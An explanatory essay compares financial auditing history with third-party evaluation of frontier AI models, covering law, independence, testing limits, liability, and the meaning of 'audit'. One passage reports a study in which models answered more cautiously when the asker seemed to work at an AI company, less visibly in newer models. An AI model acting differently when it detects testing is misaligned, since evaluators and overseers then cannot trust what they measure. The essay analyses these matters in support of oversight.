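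| A right to see evidence | 1856, in Britain's optional model rules | Mostly contracts with developers; a power for the European Commission; a right for Illinois auditors from 2028 | Partial | Moderate |
| Tested competence | By the 1890s, through British and American accountants' examinations | No recognised examination for people who test frontier models | Absent | Large |
| Independence | 1845 in Britain, with much stricter American rules from 2002 | Evaluators' own policies; legal rules in Illinois from 2028 and California from 2029 | Partial | Moderate |
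| A standard-setter | 1939, when American accountants issued their first statement on audit procedure | Several bodies that write voluntary guidance | Partial | Moderate |
| An inspector with sanctions | 2002, with the PCAOB | None | Absent | Large |
| Liability backed by insurance | 1895 for harm to an English client, with insurance later | No settled rule on what an evaluator owes, and no general duty to insure | Absent | Large |

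AI evaluation fully meets none of the eight preconditions. Auditing was useful long before it met them all. British companies had auditors for a century before the law required any training, and American auditors had no regular outside inspector until 2002. But auditors always had a stable subject to examine, so their history offers little help with evaluating AI without one.

### What the new state laws supply

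California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but have no clear way to verify that developers follow them, according to the law firm Akerman. In Illinois, an auditor will check this. But the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous once it helps beginners complete 40% of the steps in making a pathogen, and another sets its threshold at 80%. A model that reaches 60% would trigger the first developer's safeguards but not the second's, and both developers could get a clean report.

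The Illinois act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will have little to show anyone who later checks the audit.

The access clause also does not mention interviews. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He also thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, which would be hard with so few qualified people.

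Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but not to pass an examination. California is creating a public register of AI auditors under a law that its governor signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law's official summary mentions conduct rules and fees but no test of skill. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

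An auditor's independence depends partly on how many clients it has. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and charged them all the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

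In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside developers, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. This would give the evaluators access to people, but it would also increase what accountants call the familiarity threat. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information from the evaluators' findings, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects disputes over redaction to be political and commercial.

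### Safety claims are predictions

An auditor who confirms that a company held $2.4 million on 31 December is describing a past fact. Accountants also deal with some predictions, such as how many customers will fail to pay, but they can usually look at what similar customers did in earlier years. No such record exists for a claim that a new model will not help anyone build a weapon next year.

In comments on NIST's draft testing standard, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives the example of software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The software receives one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so testers know what to test. People can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, which makes it much harder to list its abilities and risks in advance.

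Testers also see far fewer conversations than users will have. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A tester who samples 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing none. If users then have 50 million conversations a day, about 500 of them will contain a dangerous answer. Attackers add to that number because they look for failures deliberately.

The Forum recommends that evaluators consider "marginal risk", which is how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is sensible, since a model that only repeats information from a library book adds little danger. But it makes the conclusion depend on what else is available as well as on the model. If someone publishes a free tool that supplies a step the model could not do, the same model may suddenly become more dangerous.

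An evaluator can check the reasoning behind a safety claim without promising that the claim will come true, just as an auditor can with a company's climate targets. That is useful, but it doesn't tell a worried customer whether the system will be safe.

### A low score may reflect a weak test

A model's score can rise with the skill of the tester, whereas a bank balance doesn't depend on how skilfully an auditor asks about it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. If a tester gives it many such tasks and allows one attempt at each, it will score about 10%. If the tester allows ten attempts at each task and counts any success, it will score about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the developer's danger limit is 50%, the model is under the limit in the first test and over it in the second. The second test is closer to what a patient attacker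 would do.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues collect evidence of this problem in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024). Changing the wording of questions or the structure of tests has substantially changed scores, and in one study scores varied across ten runs of the same science test. They also criticise Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. Meta measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards with further training, so the result was a poor guide to the real danger.

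A high score on a sound test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that one tester, using particular methods, did not find it. Favourable safety reports often rest on low scores, which are the weaker kind of evidence. A standard could require a minimum effort from testers, but somebody may still discover a better method soon after the report.

Models can also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads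 Transluce, says newer models no longer do this, so the effect is harder to spot.

Chiodo's answer is to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect a test, which resembles the unannounced visits in the Gujarat experiment. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not help evaluators anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, because sampling can show that a model behaves differently outside tests but cannot reveal a danger that no user has yet triggered.

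### Reports that go out of date

A company's cash balance also changes the day after the audit, but everyone understands that the reported figure is for a specific date. Readers of an AI report usually want to know about the model they are using now, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

They propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and would review new releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously. A certificate would list the conditions it depended on, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changed. If an auditor approved a model with a particular filter and the developer loosened the filter 12 days later, the certificate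 would be invalid until somebody reviewed the change.

It is hard to decide which changes to a model matter. Accountants can start from an amount of money, but one new line in a model's instructions may affect safety more than weeks of extra training. Auditors will never finish if they must review every change, but if the developer decides which changes are important, readers must again trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this.

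A yearly audit like the one in Illinois suits a company's procedures better than its models. A developer that releases a model every two months will release about six between reports. The auditor can still usefully check whether the company tested all six as promised, but the report gives no assurance about the next model.

### Standards, accreditation and an inspector

Paskov and colleagues propose four aims for testing standards. A result should be true of the test itself, carry over to real conditions, and come out the same when somebody repeats the test. Other organisations should be able to run the test on their own equipment. In 2024 they suggested that the EU create a group of independent researchers to keep such standards current, because rigid standards in a young field could do harm.

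Much of this could be done now. A standard could require evaluators to report the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the uncertainty in the score. Readers could then at least see from the reports that the two hacking tests described above were different. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has already published a standard called AEF-1, which covers areas including conflicts of interest, limits on access and the evaluator's freedom to choose methods. These measures don't establish what score is safe enough.

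It is also hard to know whether a standard has worked. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards increase innovation and trust, and recommends planning for a comparison group from the start. Some studies of PCAOB inspections had such a group only because foreign governments kept the inspectors out. A regulator of AI auditors could instead introduce a rule on different dates for different developers, although there are very few frontier developers to compare.

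For accreditation, Brundage and colleagues suggest several grades of certificate, with specialities such as cybersecurity or biological risk. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit, and university researchers could train for it alongside their studies. An examination could reasonably test statistics, security and ethics, but it would be a poor test of whether someone can find a new kind of failure in next year's model. It could also keep out skilled researchers if established firms wrote the questions, much as the chartered bodies once excluded many working accountants.

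The most ambitious proposal is a non-profit inspector of AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It could pay its staff more than a government agency could, and a government would approve its standards. It could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. Several governments might appoint its board, which would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep any single interest from controlling it.

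Brundage and colleagues suggest that inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. PCAOB inspectors mostly read files, so this would be a stronger check, similar to the repeated readings in Gujarat. It would also show how often two competent auditors disagree. But the developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model, and somebody would have to pay for the second audit, which would cost between $300,000 and $600,000 by the proposal's estimate for its lowest assurance level.

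Sanctions would be harder to justify at first. An inspector can fairly punish an auditor for inventing results or hiding a conflict of interest, but not for failing to use a method that nobody had agreed was necessary. California's register starts with the easier cases. The state agency will be able to investigate alleged violations, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the attorney general. The official summary does not mention routine inspections, so the agency may depend on complaints, an approach that worked badly for New York City's hiring law.

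### If a favourable report proves wrong

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. A hospital reads the report and gives the model access to its computer systems. Six months later a criminal tricks the model into shutting down some of those systems, a patient is injured, and the developer's shares fall. The table applies the rules from cases about accountants and other inspectors to this example. No court seems to have decided a claim like this against an AI evaluator yet, so the answers are tentative.

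| Who was harmed | What the evaluator might owe | Main difficulty for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Reasonable care, if it hired the evaluator | The contract may limit damages, and the developer knew more about the model |
| The hospital | Reasonable care, if the evaluator knew the hospital would use the report for this decision | Evaluators do not know most of their readers |
| An investor | Honesty, but probably not reasonable care | The evaluator did not write the report to guide investments |
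| The patient | Possibly reasonable care | The patient must show that the report led to the injury |

The patient's position differs most from the accounting cases, because those concern lost money and courts are generally more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt in a crash. A patient's lawyer could argue that an evaluator is like that inspector, though a hospital's use of a general-purpose model is much harder to foresee than a passenger's flight.

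An investor might have a stronger claim against the evaluator if the developer had sold new shares and named the evaluator, with its consent, in the registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers accountants and anyone else "whose profession gives authority" to a statement, so a court might have to decide whether AI evaluation is a profession.

A claimant who alleged carelessness would also have to show what a careful evaluator would have done. Without accepted standards, each side could find experts to support its view. The wording of the report matters too, because "we found no evidence" of an ability may be true even if the model had the ability all along.

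The Illinois law does little to change this. Its penalties, which Levi and colleagues put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, fall on developers. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives private citizens no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Injured people would have to rely on other law.

Full liability could drive evaluators away from the riskiest models. If an attack caused $1 billion of damage and a court held an evaluator 5% responsible, its share would be $50 million, or 100 times a fee of $500,000. The risk of being sued by the developer could also make evaluators more lenient. An unfavourable report could lower a company's share price, and Brundage and colleagues worry that the company might sue even if the evaluator had acted in good faith. A developer has lawyers and an obvious loss, while the people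 harmed by a lenient report may never learn that it existed.

One proposed remedy is a "safe harbour", a rule that protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. The proposals combine two kinds of protection that should be considered separately. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to misuse a model, so a researcher who tests its safeguards may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Protecting testers who act in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse what they find has little downside for the public. Developers could promise this protection in their contracts without a new law.

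Protecting evaluators from liability to people who relied on their reports is riskier. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay, and would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. That condition is hard to apply while those practices are unsettled. A cap on damages for honest mistakes might be easier to justify, provided the developer remained liable for the rest and dishonest evaluators got no protection.

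Insurance could help pay for such claims and give insurers a financial reason to check the evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether ordinary business policies may exclude harm from AI. They also want public agencies to buy from frontier developers only if they have explicit cover for it. But insurers set prices largely from past losses, and they have no record of losses from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. Such losses could also far exceed the policy's limit, and the insurer has no financial stake in losses above that limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

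### Should audits begin before the standards exist?

California legislators heard arguments for and against the bill creating a register of auditors before they passed it. According to a hearing report by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and warned that a register without standards would breed distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, called the bill "a good first step". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

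History gives some support for starting before standards are written. Accountants audited companies for decades before anyone wrote general standards, and the standards of 1939 and 1948 drew on what auditors had learned. Practice also reveals problems that a committee would miss. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested a set of interview questions and a scoring guide on two real systems, one that sorted documents for a large company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing. They found that examiners needed flexibility and that the timing of the work mattered. The trial was small and they had designed the method themselves, but they could not have learned as much from only drafting it.

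Victorian auditors had no written auditing standards, but they could count a company's cash and check that the sums in its books agreed. In the *Kingston Cotton Mill* case, arithmetic alone would have exposed the fraud. AI evaluators have no equivalent check on a claim that a model is safe, which weakens the comparison with accounting. Starting before standards were written also did harm in accounting, since auditors did not have to attend stock counts until the McKesson & Robbins fraud led to that requirement.

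Audits without criteria have already misled people about algorithms. One auditor of hiring software in New York marked tools as "passed" when most applicants' sex or race was unknown. Weak rules can also drive out good auditors, because a client who cannot tell a careful report from a careless one will probably buy the cheaper one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". The auditor who wrote it would benefit from stronger rules, but the allegations about SOC 2 reports suggest that the worry is realistic.

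California is setting up its register and writing standards at the same time. The register must open by 2029, and a companion law, SB 813, has the state convene working groups to write standards and procedures for outside examiners. The trade news site CIO Dive reports that the governor signed the two laws together. Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's register must open, whether or not the standards are ready.

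An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its logs match its public statements, and whether staff reviewed security alerts on time. These claims have criteria, and checking them would train auditors for harder questions. An overall opinion that a company's models are safe has no accepted criteria, so an auditor who gives one now is asking readers to rely on the auditor's personal judgement. Early auditors could report their findings on the narrow claims and leave out the overall opinion.

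### Should governments do the testing?

A government tester would not need a developer's fees or goodwill. A law could give it access to every model, and it could use secret information about weapons that no private firm should hold. The British and American institutes have already found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They also think it unwise to give one institution so much power over AI. In their plan, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading work.

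The argument about expertise is weaker than the one about power, because private auditors are short of specialists too, and a government could choose to pay more for them. But a government may also want to use a model in its own army or help a domestic company beat foreign rivals, and a public agency under political pressure could be as lenient as an auditor afraid of losing a client. Several examiners with different interests are less likely to make the same mistake.

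Governments could test models for weapons and cyberattack abilities, where secrecy and legal powers matter most, while private auditors examine companies' controls and records. This would ease the problems of access and payment. But a government tester would still have to decide whether a low score meant a safe model or a weak test, and its report would go out of date just as quickly.

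## Does calling the work an audit change who is accountable?

A company that pays outsiders to examine its AI model can usually choose whether to call the result an audit, an assessment or an evaluation. That choice might affect who is accountable in three ways. A statute may attach duties to the word, a court may use it to decide what someone promised, or the word may lead readers to rely more on the report.

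### Statutes, courts and readers

The effect is easiest to see in statutes. Under New York City's Local Law 144, a "fairness review" by a hiring tool's vendor would not count as the required "bias audit". The Uniform Accountancy Act, a model for US state laws, bars people without a licence from writing about a company's finances in the conventional language of licensed accountants' reports. An unlicensed bookkeeper could therefore break the law by writing that accounts "present fairly" a company's position, even if the statement is true.

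Legislators can attach the same duties to other words, though. The EU's AI Act uses the term "independent experts", yet its independence test for them is stricter than New York City's test for auditors. In December 2026, a White House statement replaced the accord's "auditor or evaluator" with "auditor" but added no duties. A law that regulates only a name is also easy to avoid. If a state let only registered people sell "AI audits", an unregistered consultant could sell the same testing as an "AI safety review" unless the law also described the work it covered.

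Most of the evidence from courts comes from accounting. In the *1136 Tenants'* case, an accounting firm lost after billing a client for an "audit" that it later said it had never agreed to do. But the judges also had a partner's admission and the firm's list of missing invoices, so we can't tell whether the firm would have won if the bill had used another word.

Consumer law can protect people who have no contract with the examiner or the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Under its policy, if a claim has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible. A developer that advertised an "independently audited" model could therefore be held responsible for a deceptive claim, even though "audit" has no agreed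 meaning in AI. The FTC would still have to show what customers took the word to mean.

We know less about how readers respond to the word "audit". Many people in Glen Gray's focus groups didn't read audit reports, which suggests they relied on the name and the signature. An experiment by Johnson, Pany and White (1983) came closer to isolating the label's effect. They gave bank loan officers the same company's accounts with different kinds of accountant's report. The officers saw more assurance in an audit than in lesser services, but the kind of report made little difference to their lending decisions. Bankers are experienced readers with other information about a borrower, so the result may not apply to a hospital choosing an AI product. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI reports.

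### The case for a narrow meaning

Companies can use an audit to look accountable without being accountable, which critics call "audit-washing". Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, argue that audits of algorithms will not make companies answer for harm while the term "audit" is ambiguous and the standards are weak. Until that changes, a company can commission a short, lenient examination and benefit from the reputation of much stricter audits.

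Others have proposed institutions to give the word "audit" a firmer meaning. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) recommends bodies like those that govern audits in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting, and says auditors should examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professional auditors who follow established standards, with public oversight. These proposals would do much more than restrict the use of the word. If a rule did only that, companies could still advertise a weak "third-party assessment", which many customers would probably find just as reassuring.

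### Evaluators who decline the word

METR, the non-profit evaluator, has refused the title of auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined before their release in 2023. METR described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed confidentiality agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. The developers had also made no formal commitment to consider its findings when deciding whether to release the models.

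METR's access to the model was poor too. METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which received several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The evaluators also couldn't train the model further for particular tasks, which might have revealed more of its abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in its published account that judging the risks reliably would require experiments on the final model, including further training by the evaluators.

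When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the final version of the model, but OpenAI still had to approve what METR published. Better access had removed one of METR's reasons for not calling its work an audit, but not the others.

METR now mostly calls its work "evaluations", "reviews" and "assessments", and described its four-company project as a "pilot assessment". The Frontier Model Forum also prefers "assessment". METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives readers more useful information than these names do, because it marks each evaluation as a "partnership" or as having "no company involvement". Of the 15 evaluations it lists, 12 were partnerships, and the three without company involvement were all of Chinese models.

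An evaluator can't control what other people call its work. Fortune has used the word "audit" for METR's work, and so have Brundage and colleagues. METR's own caution about the word still helps, because a developer or an injured customer would find it harder to argue that METR had promised an audit.

### The case for a broad meaning

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as any independent assessment that compares a specific target with stated expectations for the purpose of accountability. An auditor doesn't need a licence or a client, so journalists, campaigners and university researchers can be auditors, and people affected by a system can take part. One study they include used workshops with families and front-line workers to examine algorithms in child welfare services.

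One definition divides auditors into internal and external by whether they have a contract with the organisation they examine. This makes the "independent auditors" that large platforms hire under the EU's Digital Services Act *internal* auditors. METR would probably be internal too when it works with OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement, and external when it tests a DeepSeek model without the company's help. An accountant would find this odd, but it draws attention to a contractual relationship that readers can miss when an auditor is called "independent".

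The main argument for the broad meaning is that unofficial examiners have often had more effect than official ones. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and its work shaped much of the later research on algorithmic bias. Reporting on Facebook's advertising contributed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required the company to stop using one of its audience tools for housing adverts. When Idaho used an algorithm to determine welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against the cuts.

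Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalism had the most impact of the fields they examined. But they collected 341 academic studies through a wide search of conferences, while for journalism they picked two of the most prominent outlets. Famous investigations will look more effective than an ordinary sample of papers. Their examples still show that outsiders can force changes without a contract or a professional title, and some of the most effective work they found was done by people who didn't call it an audit.

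That last finding also weakens the case for using the word "audit" broadly. If an investigation can change a company's behaviour whatever it is called, investigators may gain little from calling it an audit. A broad meaning could help if lawmakers gave auditors a right to data, because journalists might then qualify. But lawmakers can also create that right under another name, as the Digital Services Act does for academics it calls "vetted researchers".

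### Comfort in place of scrutiny

The most general warning about the word "audit" comes from *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a British professor of accounting. In the 1980s and 1990s, British institutions began to apply the word to hospitals, universities and environmental management, among other things. Power argues that the idea spread partly because it was vague. The new audits drew authority from financial auditing, although it was hard to say how much financial auditing itself achieved.

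Power also argues that auditors tend to examine whatever an organisation can easily show them. Suppose a hospital has a procedure for reviewing deaths, and an auditor confirms that staff completed the form in 98 of 100 cases. The hospital can announce a good result, but nobody has asked whether the doctors could have prevented any of the deaths. Staff may then put more effort into the forms. In Power's account, such an audit reassures people and ends a discussion that should have continued.

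Power's book is an argument about institutions and does not measure how often this happens. The pollution audits in Gujarat provide evidence both for and against him. Under the old rules, the state had years of audits with very little scrutiny, which supports his view that audits can be empty rituals. The new rules made the reports far more accurate, so audits evidently don't have to be empty.

### HireVue's outside review

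HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, partly through recorded video interviews. By 2020 it faced heavy criticism for analysing applicants' faces, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the FTC. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to look for bias. A HireVue representative later told HR Brew (2022) that the company had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust and ease concerns.

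In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results of an "algorithmic audit" and quoted the audit's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.

ORCAA had examined much less than this suggests. Its work covered ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, including students. ORCAA (2021) describes meeting HireVue's experts and reviewing documents about how the company prepared and tested its algorithms. ORCAA also listed the steps HireVue planned to take on each priority concern. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue commissioned the audit and defined its scope.

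In an article that Low (2021) reposted, the policy researcher Alex Engler soon accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. The Markup (2021) used the episode to ask whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are "simply good PR".

HireVue accurately quoted ORCAA's own broad sentence, and HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* explained that ORCAA had audited one "representative" assessment. But a reader who saw the conclusion next to the news about facial analysis could easily think that ORCAA had cleared the whole product.

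Calling the work an "independent review" would probably have misled people nearly as much as calling it an audit. It mattered more that the conclusion didn't name the assessments it covered, and that "as advertised" is not a criterion a reader can check. Accountants' assurance standards require a report to identify both its subject matter and its criteria, and a licensing board can discipline an accountant who ignores those standards. Algorithm auditors had no such standards or board in 2021. Engler, writing for Brookings, concluded that algorithmic auditing would not produce accountability by itself, and proposed specific standards that regulators would enforce.

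### TRUSTe's missing checks

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that businesses displayed on their websites to show they met its privacy standards. An FTC attorney quoted by JD Supra said people often rely on such seals because they can't test a company's privacy claims themselves.

TRUSTe said on its website that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented in part. She objected to holding TRUSTe responsible for its clients' outdated wording, which had been accurate when TRUSTe supplied it.

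The company settled. Its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe said it had missed less than 10% of its checks, the law firm Winston & Strawn reported. Even if that is true, visitors to a website with the seal could not tell whether TRUSTe had missed that site's check.

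Under the final order, announced by the FTC (2015), TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The order also banned the company from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep detailed records of its children's privacy work for ten years. Further violations could cost up to $16,000 each, which was probably a stronger deterrent than the $200,000 payment.

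The FTC's main charge depended on TRUSTe's promise of a review every year, which investigators could check by counting the years without one. If TRUSTe had promised only "regular independent audits", its lawyers could have argued about what "regular" meant. The charge didn't depend on the word "audit" or on any professional standard for privacy seals, and the FTC didn't have to show that any certified website had mishandled personal data.

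This kind of enforcement is slow. The earliest missed checks were eight years old when the FTC announced the case. It also targets false statements more than weak examinations. If TRUSTe had spent only five minutes a year checking each website, its claim to recheck them might still have been literally true.

### Do the duties matter more than the name?

One view is that duties, access and sanctions make an examiner accountable, and that the name "audit" follows once they exist. The Gujarat experiment strongly supports this view. Plants had "environmental audits" under both the old rules and the new ones, so the name can't explain why the reports improved.

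Sometimes, however, a term has been required before its meaning was settled. In 1941 the SEC began to require the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which put pressure on accountants to decide what it meant. The same words in the Illinois law may have this effect in AI. A name can also determine which existing duties apply. For example, an American accountant must be independent to audit a client's accounts but not to compile them.

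Calling the work an "audit" changes who is accountable mainly where a law, a contract or a profession has already given the word a meaning. Few have done so for frontier models as of late 2026. If a developer publishes an "audit" of its model, the title alone doesn't give the examiner an auditor's legal duties, and the developer risks little unless it also makes a specific claim that turns out to be false. Readers may still trust the work more than they should. The evidence for this comes from financial accounts and privacy seals, but testing it for AI would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give hospital managers the same report under the titles "audit", "assessment" and "evaluation", then ask which risks they think the examiner has ruled out.
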